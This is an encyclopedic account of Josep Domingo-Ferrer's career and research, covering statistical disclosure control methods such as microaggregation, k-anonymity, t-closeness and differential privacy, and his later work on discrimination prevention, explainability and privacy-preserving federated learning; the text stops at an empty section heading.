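# Josep Domingo-Ferrer: career and work, from statistical disclosure control to trustworthy machine learning

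## Education, career and honours

Josep Domingo-Ferrer (born in Sabadell, near Barcelona, in 1965) is a professor of computer science at Universitat Rovira i Virgili (URV), the public university of Tarragona in Catalonia. He became known for his work in statistical disclosure control, the study of how to release data or statistics so that users learn about a population but not about identifiable people. Since the 2010s he has worked increasingly on the fairness and security of machine learning, and on how much can be learned from a trained model about the people in its training data.

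### The problem of disclosure

Statistical disclosure control starts from the difficulty that every statistical office has to publish something useful from answers that households and firms gave in confidence. Tables of totals are enough for some users, but researchers often want microdata, a file with one record per person, household or firm, so that they can run analyses the office never thought of. Removing the names from such a file does not make it safe.

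Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, explains why by dividing the columns of a file into identifiers, quasi-identifiers and confidential attributes. Identifiers, such as passport numbers, point to one person outright, and no office should release them. Quasi-identifiers, such as gender, age, job and postcode, point to nobody on their own, but an attacker may find the same combination beside a name in a public list such as an electoral roll. Confidential attributes are the sensitive values, income or diagnosis for example. Here is an invented file of five patients, with the identifiers already gone:

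| Record | Age (quasi-identifier) | Job (quasi-identifier) | Postcode (quasi-identifier) | Diagnosis (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | Notary | 43870 | Diabetes |
| 2 | 41 | Teacher | 43007 | Cancer |
| 3 | 41 | Teacher | 43007 | Cancer |
| 4 | 34 | Nurse | 43001 | Asthma |
| 5 | 34 | Nurse | 43001 | Fracture |

Suppose the file covers every patient of one clinic, and a neighbour of the notary knows that he goes there. She can link record 1 to him, which is reidentification (or identity disclosure). She can then see that he has diabetes, which is attribute disclosure, meaning that she learns a person's confidential value from a release. Either can happen without the other. Someone who knows one of the teachers cannot tell whether record 2 or record 3 is hers, but still learns that she has cancer because both records have the same diagnosis. If the clinic deletes the last column,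 the neighbour can still identify the notary's record but finds nothing confidential in it. The nurses are the best protected people in the table because they share their quasi-identifiers but have different diagnoses.

The neighbour can be sure because the file covers every patient. If the clinic had released only a sample, record 1 might belong to another 58-year-old notary from the same postcode.

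Machine learning has introduced another kind of disclosure, membership disclosure, in which an attacker learns only that a given record was in a model's training data. Domingo-Ferrer considers this weaker than identity or attribute disclosure, except when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive condition. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on people with a certain disease, an attacker who learned that someone was in the data would also learn that person's diagnosis.

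### Degrees and posts

Domingo-Ferrer received a degree in computer science from the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1988 and a doctorate there in 1991. In 1990, during his doctorate, he was a visiting student at Siemens's central research department in Munich and at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, according to his curriculum vitae on the Academia Europaea site (*Joseph Domingo-Ferrer*, 2012). He also has a mathematics degree from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, which he received in 1995 according to the *Memòria*, the yearbook of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans. His recent biographies also list a master's degree in philosophy from Paris Nanterre.

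After his doctorate he worked in engineering, first on communications at the Supercomputing Center of Catalonia (1991–1992) and then on systems at the University of Barcelona (1992–1993). He moved to Tarragona in January 1994 for a post in statistics and operations research, and did not change to computer science until November 1997, according to the list of positions in Academia Europaea's *Josep Domingo-Ferrer*. This may help explain why so much of his later work applies computer science to problems from official statistics. He was dean of URV's School of Engineering from 2002 to 2005, became a full professor in 2003 and became head of the department of computer engineering and mathematics in 2006. Academia Europaea's list still marks the headship as current, but its newest entry is from 2012, and his biographies from 2025 and 2026 do not mention the post.

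In 2007 he founded the UNESCO Chair in Data Privacy at URV and became its holder. It is unclear whether he still holds it, and the chair may well have lapsed. It is listed in *Josep Domingo Ferrer*, a profile with figures from March 2023 on the site of the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies (ICREA), but not in the biography published with his keynote abstract *Does machine learning compromise the privacy of training data?* (2026). The chair's name also appears in the titles of the conference proceedings he edited in 2018 and 2020, but not in those of 2022 and 2024.

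URV made him a distinguished professor in 2013. In 2015 he became academic director of the Serra Húnter plan, a Catalan scheme that recruits and retains university professors by international criteria. By then he also sat on the ethics advisory board of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. In 2022 he chaired the computer science and informatics panel for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers.

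He has held visiting posts at Princeton (2004), Leuven (2005), Roma Tre (2011), Maynooth and Beihang (both 2015) and Cambridge (2016). Cyber Occitanie's *Lecturers*, the speakers' page for a week of cybersecurity lectures in 2025, describes him as an invited professor at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, a systems analysis and architecture laboratory that belongs to France's national research organisation. This newer post explains why his 2025 paper about privacy attacks lists LAAS-CNRS as his second address, after URV. His main post remained in Tarragona, and the 2026 biography does not mention the one in Toulouse.

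### CRISES, CYBERCAT and their funders

At URV he leads the research group CRISES, which works on security and privacy. RENIC's *CRISES*, a profile from about the start of 2021 on the site of a Spanish cybersecurity research network, lists thirteen researchers. Their subjects include data anonymization, private search queries, anonymous authentication, privacy in networks of connected devices, and cryptographic protocols. Oriol Farràs studies secret sharing, in which several parties each hold a piece of a secret and only certain combinations of them can recover it. Jordi Castellà-Roca and Alexandre Viejo have designed systems that let a city control access to a low-emission zone while protecting drivers' privacy.

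Domingo-Ferrer's first project at Tarragona began in 1995 and was the first of seven he led under Spain's national research plan. He later had contracts with the US Census Bureau (2000–2001), Cornell University (2004–2005) and Yahoo! Research (2010–2011). Of these clients, the Census Bureau was the closest match to his early work, since it has to protect confidentiality in statistics covering a whole country. By the time he was admitted to the Catalan academy, he had taken part in fifteen Catalan projects, twenty Spanish, eleven European, four American, two Chinese and one Australian, according to the academy's yearbook.

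ARES was probably the largest of these by number of people. He coordinated this security and privacy team from 2007 to 2013 with funding from CONSOLIDER, a Spanish programme for strong research teams. It had a budget of 5.5 million euros and more than a hundred members at six universities. In early 2017 he was coordinating two later projects, CLARUS and CO-UTILITY, according to an earlier ICREA profile, *Josep Domingo-Ferrer*, with figures from that time. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded CLARUS, on privacy in cloud computing. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded CO-UTILITY, on protocols in which each participant's best way to help itself also helps the others. Co-utility is his own idea, and it recurs in much of his later work.

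It also became part of the founding principles of CYBERCAT, the Center for Cybersecurity Research of Catalonia, which he founded in 2018 and still leads. URV coordinates the centre, which brings together groups from six Catalan universities, including the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC). According to UOC's *CYBERCAT, a research centre for computer security and data privacy, is launched* (2018), the centre was presented publicly in Barcelona on 8 May of that year. It began with seven research groups and, according to another UOC notice (2018), over a hundred researchers. UPC's *Launch of CYBERCAT, an interuniversity research centre for cybersecurity and data privacy* states that the centre's researchers should collect as little information from users as they can and design security protocols that benefit all parties, so that nobody has a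 reason to break them.

### Collaborators

Domingo-Ferrer seldom publishes alone, and four co-authors matter most for the work described in the following sections. His page on dblp, a bibliography of computer science publications, lists his publications with each of them.

David Sánchez is a member of CRISES. Much of his research concerns the meaning of words and categories, which makes it possible to anonymize text and other data that cannot be averaged. In 2016, he, Domingo-Ferrer and Sergio Martínez published a comment in *Science* on a well-known paper about reidentifying people from credit card records. He has also worked with Domingo-Ferrer on ridesharing without a central company, on document anonymization and, in the 2020s, on federated learning, which trains a shared model from updates computed on participants' own devices.

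Alberto Blanco-Justicia, also of CRISES, began with cryptography. One of his early papers with Domingo-Ferrer describes a way for a group of people to prove how many they are, and so claim a group discount, without revealing who they are. Around 2019 the two turned to machine learning, first using simple decision trees to explain complicated models and then working on security in federated learning. In 2020 they also published a method for building ethical values into cybersecurity, a subject related to Domingo-Ferrer's philosophy degree. Blanco-Justicia is the first author of their 2025 survey on making large language models forget chosen training data.

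Krishnamurty Muralidhar, of the University of Oklahoma, has been his main collaborator in questioning accepted ideas about privacy. In 2016 they proposed treating every anonymization method as a kind of permutation, a reshuffling of values among records. With Maria Bras-Amorós, they later used that view to derive general measures of confidentiality and usefulness. In 2020, with Martínez, they disputed that differential privacy protects released microdata. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. In 2023 Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar argued that reconstructing a database from published statistics is harder than many people suppose.

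Over a decade lasting until at least 2025, Domingo-Ferrer and Jordi Soria-Comas looked for ways to keep data useful under differential privacy. They often began with microaggregation, which replaces the values in small groups of similar records with the group's average. They also devised a looser variant called individual differential privacy, and extended randomized response to cover several questions at once. Randomized response is an old survey technique in which people give partly random answers. Their 2017 paper on synthetic data won the best paper award at the ARES security conference. The conference is unrelated to the Spanish team of the same name.

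These partnerships overlap. In 2024, Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote a paper with Sánchez, Muralidhar, Blanco-Justicia and Najeeb Jebreel on an alleged threat to the privacy of census records.

### Journals and conferences

Domingo-Ferrer was already one of the editors-in-chief of the specialist journal *Transactions on Data Privacy* when the Catalan academy admitted him, and ICREA's profile still listed him in that position in 2023. According to the academy's yearbook, he was also an associate editor of four journals when he was admitted: the *Journal of Official Statistics*, *Knowledge and Information Systems*, *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* and *Computer Communications*. By late 2020, RENIC's profile listed the first two roles as current and the other two as past.

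He has long been involved in Privacy in Statistical Databases, a biennial conference for data anonymization practitioners and researchers. He co-edited the proceedings of the meetings in Valencia (2018), Tarragona (2020, with Muralidhar), Paris (2022) and Antibes Juan-les-Pins (2024). According to ICREA, he had chaired 22 international conferences by 2023.

Domingo-Ferrer wrote or co-wrote sixteen entries in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Database Systems* (2018), including those on basic terms in statistical disclosure control such as microdata, disclosure risk, k-anonymity and microaggregation.

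### Honours

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a Fellow in its class of 2012 for "contributions to technologies conciliating privacy, security and functionality in statistical databases". Several of his biographies give 2011, probably because the IEEE announces each class late in the previous year. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him a Distinguished Scientist, a grade below ACM Fellow.

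Academia Europaea elected Domingo-Ferrer to its informatics section in 2012, and the International Statistical Institute elected him the same year. The Institut d'Estudis Catalans elected him in 2016, after Pilar Bayer presented him to its plenary session in December 2015. The Catalan government awarded him the Narcís Monturiol medal for scientific and technological merit in 2012, Google gave him a Faculty Research Award in 2014, and France made him a knight of the Ordre des Palmes Académiques. He holds five patents, and between 2006 and 2008 he won or shared four prizes for business ideas and new companies.

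The ICREA Acadèmia award is a five-year research grant for professors at Catalonia's public universities. In its first round, in 2008, 350 professors applied for 40 awards. ICREA's list of holders shows that Domingo-Ferrer won in 2008, 2013 and 2018. He probably won again in the 2023 round, since the 2018 grant would have run out around 2023 and his 2026 biography still describes him as an ICREA-Acadèmia research professor. ICREA's decision for that round does not confirm this, because it identifies the winners by applicant number and not by name.

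Domingo-Ferrer was among the top one per cent of cited computer scientists as of August 2015, according to his RENIC profile, which bases the ranking on Essential Science Indicators, a commercial citation database. ICREA's 2023 profile calls him the world's most cited researcher in data protection, but names no database or method. It also lists more than 483 publications and an h-index of 69, meaning that 69 of them had at least 69 citations each. Six years earlier, ICREA had put the figures at 400 and 48.

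## Methods for anonymizing personal data

### Microaggregation

Domingo-Ferrer has worked on microaggregation for more than two decades, and several of his later methods build on it. To microaggregate a dataset, the data holder chooses a minimum group size, k, puts similar records together in groups of at least k, and replaces every value with its group's average.

Suppose six households earn 18, 20, 22, 40, 44 and 48 thousand euros a year, and k is 3. The best groups are {18, 20, 22} and {40, 44, 48}. Each income is replaced by its group's average, so the published file contains 20 three times and 44 three times. The loss, measured as the sum of squared differences between true and published incomes, is 8 for the first group and 32 for the second, or 40 in total. The groups {18, 20, 40} and {22, 44, 48} have averages of 26 and 38 and a loss of 688. Both groupings hide each household among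 three and keep the overall average at 32, but the second removes most of the gap between poor and rich. With k at 6, every published income would be 32 and the loss would be 904.

One can try every grouping of six records, but a real file has far too many possible groupings. When Domingo-Ferrer and Mateo-Sanz took up the problem in *Practical data-oriented microaggregation for statistical disclosure control* (2002), nobody knew a fast way to find the best one. Existing methods ranked the records and cut the ranking into groups of equal size. If a seventh household earned 23 thousand, cutting groups of three from the bottom would put it with the high earners. Domingo-Ferrer and Mateo-Sanz let group sizes vary so that groups could match the natural clusters in the data. For files with several columns, they also compared whole records, whereas earlier methods had first reduced each record to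 a single number. Other researchers later found an efficient exact method for a single column. For several columns the problem is NP-hard, so practical methods produce a good grouping but not necessarily the best one.

### k-anonymity and t-closeness

Microaggregation came from statistics, while computer scientists developed the related idea of k-anonymity, as Domingo-Ferrer and Sramka explain in *Disclosure Control by Computer Scientists*. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values is shared by at least k records. An attacker who knows someone's age, job and postcode then finds at least k candidates, and should have at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney, who proposed the idea in 1998, achieved k-anonymity by making values less precise (an age of 41 becomes 40–49) or deleting them.

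In 2005 Domingo-Ferrer and Vicenç Torra proposed microaggregation as another way to achieve k-anonymity. If the data holder groups records by all their quasi-identifiers together and averages those values within each group, everyone in a group has the same values and the file is k-anonymous. An average is still a number, which is easier to analyse than a range. For ordered categories, such as levels of education, a median can replace the average.

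Their algorithm, MDAV, finds the record furthest from the average of all the records and groups it with its k − 1 nearest neighbours. It then does the same around the record furthest from the first one, and repeats both steps on the remaining records. The six incomes average 32, and 48 is the furthest from that, so MDAV groups 48 with 44 and 40. The other three form the second group, which gives the better of the two groupings above.

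k-anonymity does not protect people like the two teachers in the invented clinic file, whose shared diagnosis gave them away. The diagnoses need not even be identical, as Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"*, show with sample records from a Californian hospital. These three patients share all their quasi-identifiers, some of which appear here:

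| Age | Postcode | Days in hospital | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57–70 | 93551–93560 | 1–2 | Breast cancer |
| 57–70 | 93551–93560 | 1–2 | Kidney cancer |
| 57–70 | 93551–93560 | 1–2 | Stomach cancer |

Anyone who can place a patient in this group learns that the patient has cancer.

An early remedy, l-diversity, requires at least l well-represented confidential values in each group. Meeting this requirement can expose people when a value is rare. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) describes a file in which 1% of people have a disease. A group in which half the people have the disease is as diverse as possible for a yes-or-no value. But anyone who learns that a person is in that group can raise their estimate of the chance that the person has the disease from 1% to 50%.

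t-closeness instead compares each group with the whole file. The distribution of the confidential values in any group may differ from their distribution in the file by at most a distance t, so finding someone's group reveals little that the overall figures do not. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *t-Closeness through Microaggregation*, showed how to get there by microaggregation. One of their algorithms sorts the records by the confidential value, cuts the list into k slices, and builds each group by taking one record from each slice. If income is the confidential value and k is 3, the slices are {18, 20}, {22, 40} and {44, 48}, and the groups could be {18, 22, 44} and {20, 40, 48}. The incomes stay as they are, and only the quasi-identifiers get blurred. They get blurred more than under plain k-anonymity, because people with such different incomes tend to have less in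 common. And if everyone in the file has the same disease, even t = 0 gives it away.

### Differential privacy, and how averaging lowers its noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, makes no assumption about what the attacker already knows. Take any two data sets X₁ and X₂ that differ in one record. A randomized procedure κ is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

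Pr[κ(X₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[κ(X₂) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less any output can reveal about whether a given person is in the data. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that the person is in the data can become at most about 52% certain when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.995% when it is 10.

The usual way to satisfy the inequality is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is shaped like a bell with a sharp peak. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity of the question (the most that one record can change the answer) divided by ε. Suppose 1,000 people each earn between 0 and 100,000 euros. One person can change the average by at most 100 euros, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 100 euros and the answer remains useful. Publishing the 1,000 incomes one by one would require a scale of 100,000 euros, which is too much noise for the published incomes to be useful.

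Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) tried to reduce this difficulty in *Enhancing data utility in differential privacy via microaggregation-based k-anonymity* by microaggregating the file first and then adding the noise to the averages. In a group of k records, one person can change the average by only 1/k as much as she can change her own value.

Changing one record may also change which records belong to which group, and MDAV might rearrange all the groups. The records therefore need a fixed ordering, so that each group differs in at most one record after the change. In the worst case, this happens in all n/k groups of a file of n records. If one person's value can vary by up to Δ, the total change is at most (n/k) × (Δ/k) = nΔ/k². This is smaller than Δ, the sensitivity without averaging, only when k is larger than the square root of n.

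For the 1,000 incomes, k must therefore be at least 32. Groups of 20 would raise the noise scale from 100,000 euros to 250,000, while groups of 50 would lower it to 40,000 and groups of 100 to 10,000. However, larger groups also blur the data more. The condition is harder to meet in large files, since four million records would need groups of more than 2,000.

In *Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (2015), the group next sorted and averaged each column separately. When a value moves within a sorted column, the resulting shifts add up to at most Δ, so the averages change by at most Δ/k in total, however long the file is. With groups of 50, the income column would need a noise scale of only 2,000 euros. However, the columns must share ε, so the noise grows with the number of columns.

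Others have adopted the approach, including Iftikhar, Wang and Lin in *Publishing Differentially Private Datasets via Stable Microaggregation* (2019). *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases* (Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) combines microaggregation with individual differential privacy, which applies the inequality only to the actual file and its neighbours, whereas the standard definition applies it to every possible pair of neighbouring files. This variant needs less noise but gives up some protection against membership disclosure.

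### Anonymization as permutation

It is hard to compare how well averaging, adding noise and generating synthetic records protect personal data, because the techniques seem unrelated. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar proposed a common way to view them in *New Directions in Anonymization* (2015; published in a journal in 2016), arguing that any method that masks records has the same effect as reordering the values within each column and then adding a little noise.

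They demonstrate this with a file of 20 records. Masking changes one value from 103.69, the tenth smallest in its column, to 108.18, the fourteenth smallest. The fourteenth smallest original value was 108.21, so one can describe the masking as swapping 103.69 for 108.21 and then subtracting 0.03. This correction is small because it must not change any rank. Nearly all the protection against linking records comes from the reordering, and one can compare two methods by how far each moves the ranks.

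People can also use this to check their own protection, and they need only their own record and the published file. The third person in the example contributed the values 100.87, 902.21 and 5108.54. She finds the closest published value in each column, and these rank 8th, 2nd and 16th. If a published record had exactly those ranks, it would probably be hers. The nearest record has ranks 12, 3 and 12, so the largest gap is 4, which Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar call her permutation distance. She also checks that the published values within that distance vary enough, because near-identical values would not protect her.

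Whether a distance of 4 is safe depends on how easily it could arise by chance. Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar imagine an attacker who has the whole original file and wants only to match its records to the published ones. The attacker can build fake records by drawing values at random from each column and see how closely those match. In a file of 1,000 records with very little noise, 94% of the real records had a match within distance 5, against about 0.1% of the fake ones, so the attacker could trust the matches. With much more noise, the match distances of real and fake records were practically indistinguishable. Since this attacker never needs to know how the masking worked, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar recommend that data holders publish their methods and settings, which many statistical offices withheld, and keep only the random seeds secret.

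*General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar and Bras-Amorós, 2020) defines confidentiality and utility scores between 0 and 1. The main confidentiality score is the product of the terms 1 − ρ², where each ρ is a correlation, calculated on ranks, between a combination of the original columns and a combination of the masked columns. This score is 0 if masking leaves the order of values unchanged in even one column. The utility score measures how well the masked file preserves the relationships between columns.

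They applied both scores to 1,080 census records with up to four financial columns. Microaggregated files kept a utility above 0.9 at every k they tried, up to 500. For most settings, differential privacy had much lower utility and much higher confidentiality. However, the comparison was a hard test for differential privacy, because they added noise to individual records without averaging, and the financial amounts were so unevenly spread that even ε = 100 required a lot of noise.

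Synthetic data needed a third score, because no synthetic record corresponds to a particular real one and the ordinary score is close to 1 regardless of what the file reveals. The new score is calculated by sorting both files by each column in turn and looking for the closest fit. For synthetic data imitating a file with highly correlated columns, the ordinary score was 0.99 and the new one was 0.03.

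### The dispute over credit-card records

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli et al., 2015), published in *Science* in January 2015, seemed to show that anonymization had failed. The data covered three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, with names and account numbers removed. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people. Also knowing the approximate prices raised the risk of reidentification by 22% on average.

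Even when shops were merged into clusters of 350, dates into 15-day windows and prices into broad bands, ten purchases were enough to single out more than 80% of people, though four singled out fewer than 15%. De Montjoye and colleagues concluded that making such data less precise would probably not be enough on its own to anonymize it.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer replied in *Science* in March 2016. They make three objections in the version they later posted, *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018). First, the 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population, so someone unique in the file might not be unique in the country. Second, even if a record is unique, an attacker must link it to a source with names to identify the person. Third, the coarsening was poor because it used ranges fixed in advance and treated each column separately,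 which cannot guarantee that unique combinations disappear.

De Montjoye's team could not share the card data for contractual and privacy reasons, so Sánchez and colleagues used 3,985,166 discharge records covering all Californian hospital patients in 2009. Some values in the public file were masked, and the researchers filled these in with plausible ones to recreate the original risk. An attacker who knew all nine quasi-identifiers could single out almost 75% of the records. After k-anonymization, the attacker could single out none, and the chance of a correct guess was 1/k. Fixed coarsening left 51 unique records even when it divided every column into two ranges.

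By definition, k-anonymity with k = 2 leaves no patient unique. The file also lost less information this way than when each column was divided into eight fixed ranges, which still left some patients unique. Sánchez and colleagues then added t-closeness, which removed the risk of learning from a patient's group that the hospital had charged over $100,000 but slightly increased the loss of information.

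De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that the hospital file bore "no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", on which these methods fail. They have a point, because the hospital file has only nine quasi-identifiers per stay and no way to connect one patient's stays. The card file connects all of a customer's purchases, and an attacker might know any of them. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledged that linking a patient's stays would raise the risk. They mentioned but did not test a form of k-anonymity for linked transactions, which protects against an attacker who knows up to a set number of them. Their criticism of the coarsening holds, but they did not show that a properly anonymized card file would still be useful.

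Files that track people over time have continued to raise privacy problems. In *Breaking Anonymity at Scale*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) studied a public file of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, whose publishers had disguised the place and dates. They used population density and daily rhythms to identify both. Either side could cite this result, as further evidence that movement data are hard to anonymize or as another case of poor anonymization.

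### Getting both privacy and utility

Domingo-Ferrer returned to the choice between k-anonymity and differential privacy in his October 2025 paper with Sánchez. Both models are meant to guarantee privacy in advance, so that the data holder does not have to test each release for leaks. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez examine how far each model provides that guarantee, and find that the shortcomings of k-anonymity are easier to fix.

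In 2022, an attack called downcoding exposed a fault in k-anonymity. If a data holder makes values no vaguer than k-anonymity strictly requires, an attacker who knows this rule can sometimes work out the original values. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez respond that hardly anyone uses the strict minimum, which is very hard to compute, and that averages do not reveal the values that went into them. The inventor of the attack also used LinkedIn to reidentify three students in a k-anonymized file from the online course provider edX.

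In 2012, Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer proposed probabilistic k-anonymity as a repair to k-anonymity. It drops the requirement that k records look the same and instead requires that no attacker can link a record to its owner with a probability above 1/k. A data holder can then, for example, randomly shuffle the ages within each group, which leaves the average and spread of ages in the file unchanged.

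*Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* points out that the probability of re-identification may not be 1/k, because the candidates in a group may not be equally likely. If 95% of the people surveyed were women and half the candidates for a record are men, a sensible attacker will guess a woman. The new definition, probabilistic k-anonymity, rules this out by definition, but the data holder still has to show that her method satisfies it, which requires assumptions about what attackers know.

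The new definition still may not protect people whose data are released more than once. Suppose a patient is one of three possible matches for a record in one hospital's file and one of three for a record in another's. If she is the only person in both groups, the two files together identify her.

Differential privacy handles this better because the values of ε add up, but the total grows quickly. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez report that projects which began with ε at or below 1 ended with two- or three-digit totals. At that level the formal guarantee protects almost nothing, and the data holder must test for leaks. They also say that any ε above zero calls for such tests. This seems too strong, because at ε = 0.1 the inequality still limits what an attacker can learn about membership, without any test. Their practical objection is more convincing. An ε that small usually ruins a file of individual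 records, partly because common records get as much noise as the rare ones that are at risk.

They therefore recommend probabilistic k-anonymity, with l-diversity or t-closeness added, for publishing files of records. Differential privacy suits the purpose Dwork designed it for, answering statistical questions about data that stay with their holder. They consider neither family of methods good enough for files that an office repeatedly updates and publishes.

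## Work on fairness, explanation, federated learning and unlearning

### Preventing discrimination

Domingo-Ferrer's anonymization methods alter a file before anyone else uses it. By 2011 he and Sara Hajian, a doctoral student, were applying the same approach to discrimination. If a bank has long refused loans to foreigners, for example, a program trained on its old decisions will learn to refuse them too. Deleting the nationality column does not solve this, because other columns, such as postcode, may reveal nearly the same thing. Deleting those as well would discard much useful information, as Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer explain in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods* (2013).

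They look instead at the rules that software extracts from past records, such as "foreign worker in New York → not hired". A rule's confidence is the share of records matching its conditions that have the stated outcome. To score a rule that mentions a protected group, they divide its confidence by the confidence of the same rule without the group. Dino Pedreschi and colleagues had introduced this ratio, called elift, a few years earlier.

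Suppose 100 people apply for jobs in New York and 40 of them are foreign. Employers reject 20 of the foreign applicants and 12 of the other 60. The rule that foreign applicants in New York are rejected has a confidence of 50%, the rule that New York applicants are rejected has a confidence of 32%, and elift is 0.50/0.32 = 1.56. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer count a rule as discriminatory if its elift reaches a threshold, for example 1.25. The 1.25 figure comes from the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is evidence of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's.

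The data holder can then change records until elift falls below 1.25. Changing the outcomes of nine successful non-foreign applicants to rejections raises the overall rejection rate to 41% and lowers elift to 1.22. Alternatively, relabelling eleven successful non-foreign applicants as foreign lowers elift to 1.23. In both cases the method picks the records whose alteration will disturb other rules least. Changing outcomes improves foreigners' position only relative to other applicants, and the altered file would still fail the four-fifths rule, because 50% of foreign applicants and 65% of the others get jobs in it (a ratio of 0.77).

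A third method applies when most rejections of foreign applicants have a legitimate reason, such as lack of experience. The data holder changes the rejections of experienced foreign applicants into job offers until inexperience accounts for the rejections that remain.

Some rules discriminate without mentioning a protected group. "Postcode 10451 → not hired" is an example if most people who live there are foreign. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer use a second measure, elb, for these rules. It combines a rule with background knowledge of this kind to estimate a lower bound on how strongly the rule discriminates.

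In the thesis *Simultaneous discrimination prevention and privacy protection in data publishing and mining* (2013), supervised by Domingo-Ferrer and Pedreschi, Hajian found that preventing discrimination and protecting privacy together distorts the data no more, or only slightly more, than protecting privacy alone. Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) then compared two ways of doing both when publishing patterns found in data. The methods based on k-anonymity balanced protection and data quality better than those based on differential privacy. The group has kept the earlier work available through Martínez's *Python library for direct and indirect discrimination prevention in data mining* (2022).

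### Explaining decisions

Microaggregation reappeared in machine learning as a way to explain decisions. *Machine learning explainability via microaggregation and shallow decision trees* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) dealt with models too complicated for people to follow, such as neural networks. A common remedy is to train a decision tree to imitate the network, because a tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. But a tree that imitates the whole network may be too large to read. One such tree had 2,935 nodes in an early test in 2019 on 20,000 artificial training records.

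The group therefore uses many small trees. The model's owner microaggregates the training records, then trains a separate tree on each cluster. When someone asks about a decision, the owner finds the cluster average closest to that person's record and returns that average with the cluster's tree. A larger k protects the people in the training data better but also produces larger trees.

In the 2019 test, the nearest tree agreed with the neural network on about 90% of decisions. Agreement rose to as much as 97% when the owner checked the three nearest trees and returned the first that gave the same answer as the network. Agreement is a generous measure of an explanation, because a tree may give the same answer for a different reason. At small values of k, some clusters contained only one outcome, so their trees had no splits and explained nothing.

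In *Explaining misclassification and attacks in deep learning via random forests*, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer used collections of small decision trees to find which features led to a model's mistakes. They also did this for federated models that had been attacked, which can help to diagnose the attacks.

### Privacy against security in federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates to produce the next model. The raw data never leave the participants, but the server can sometimes reconstruct them from an update. Participants can prevent this by encrypting their updates so that the server obtains only their total, or by adding noise, which makes the model less accurate.

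Hiding the updates also protects attackers, because most defences require the server to inspect each update. A malicious participant can send a bad update to ruin the model, or a poisoned one to make it commit particular mistakes. Such conflicts recur in Domingo-Ferrer's later work. The cybersecurity method that he and Blanco-Justicia published in 2020 is a general way to handle them, using a graph of ethical values and their relations.

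#### Hiding the sender

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol that lets the server read every update but hides who sent it. The protocol relies on co-utility, which requires that nobody gains by departing from the protocol, everyone does better by taking part than by staying out, and no other protocol would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

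Suppose Anna computes an update, encrypts it so that only the server can read it, and passes it to another participant, Biel. Biel passes it on to a third participant with probability p, and otherwise delivers it to the server. The third participant faces the same choice. If p is 1/2, an update goes through two relays on average. Anna never delivers her own update, because then the server could guess that whoever delivered an update had probably computed it.

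Biel helps because he may gain reputation. If the server finds the update good, Anna and the first relay each receive half of a fixed reward. Later relays get nothing, but no relay knows whether it is the first, so each has a reason to help. If all relays shared the reward, Biel would deliver every update immediately to avoid splitting it, and he would then know that whoever handed it to him was the author. Reputation matters because participants are reluctant to relay updates from people with a low one, and the server may discard those people's deliveries unread.

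When the server finds a bad update, randomly chosen participants trace it back through the relays that forwarded it. Each relay avoids punishment by showing the signed message in which it received the update. The participant that created the update has no such message and loses reputation. The randomly chosen participants also keep the reputation scores, so the server does not learn whom they punished.

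Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 participants over 500 rounds. Ninety were always honest, and the other ten sent a bad update 80% of the time. Reputations had a correlation of 0.998 with behaviour. The server discarded 2,831 of the 50,000 updates unread. Once reputations had settled, about 80% of the discarded updates were bad and the rest were good. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of a trained model. The protocol requires little computation. Encrypting an update of 900,000 parameters takes about 0.29 seconds on a phone, compared with 3,111 seconds for a form of encryption that would let the server add up updates without reading them.

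The protocol relies on the server not colluding with first relays, who know where updates came from. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider collusion unlikely because participants know each other only by pseudonyms. A bigger weakness is that an update's content may identify the participant who sent it even if their name is hidden, for example if the server can reconstruct a photograph of them from it.

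#### Swapping fragments

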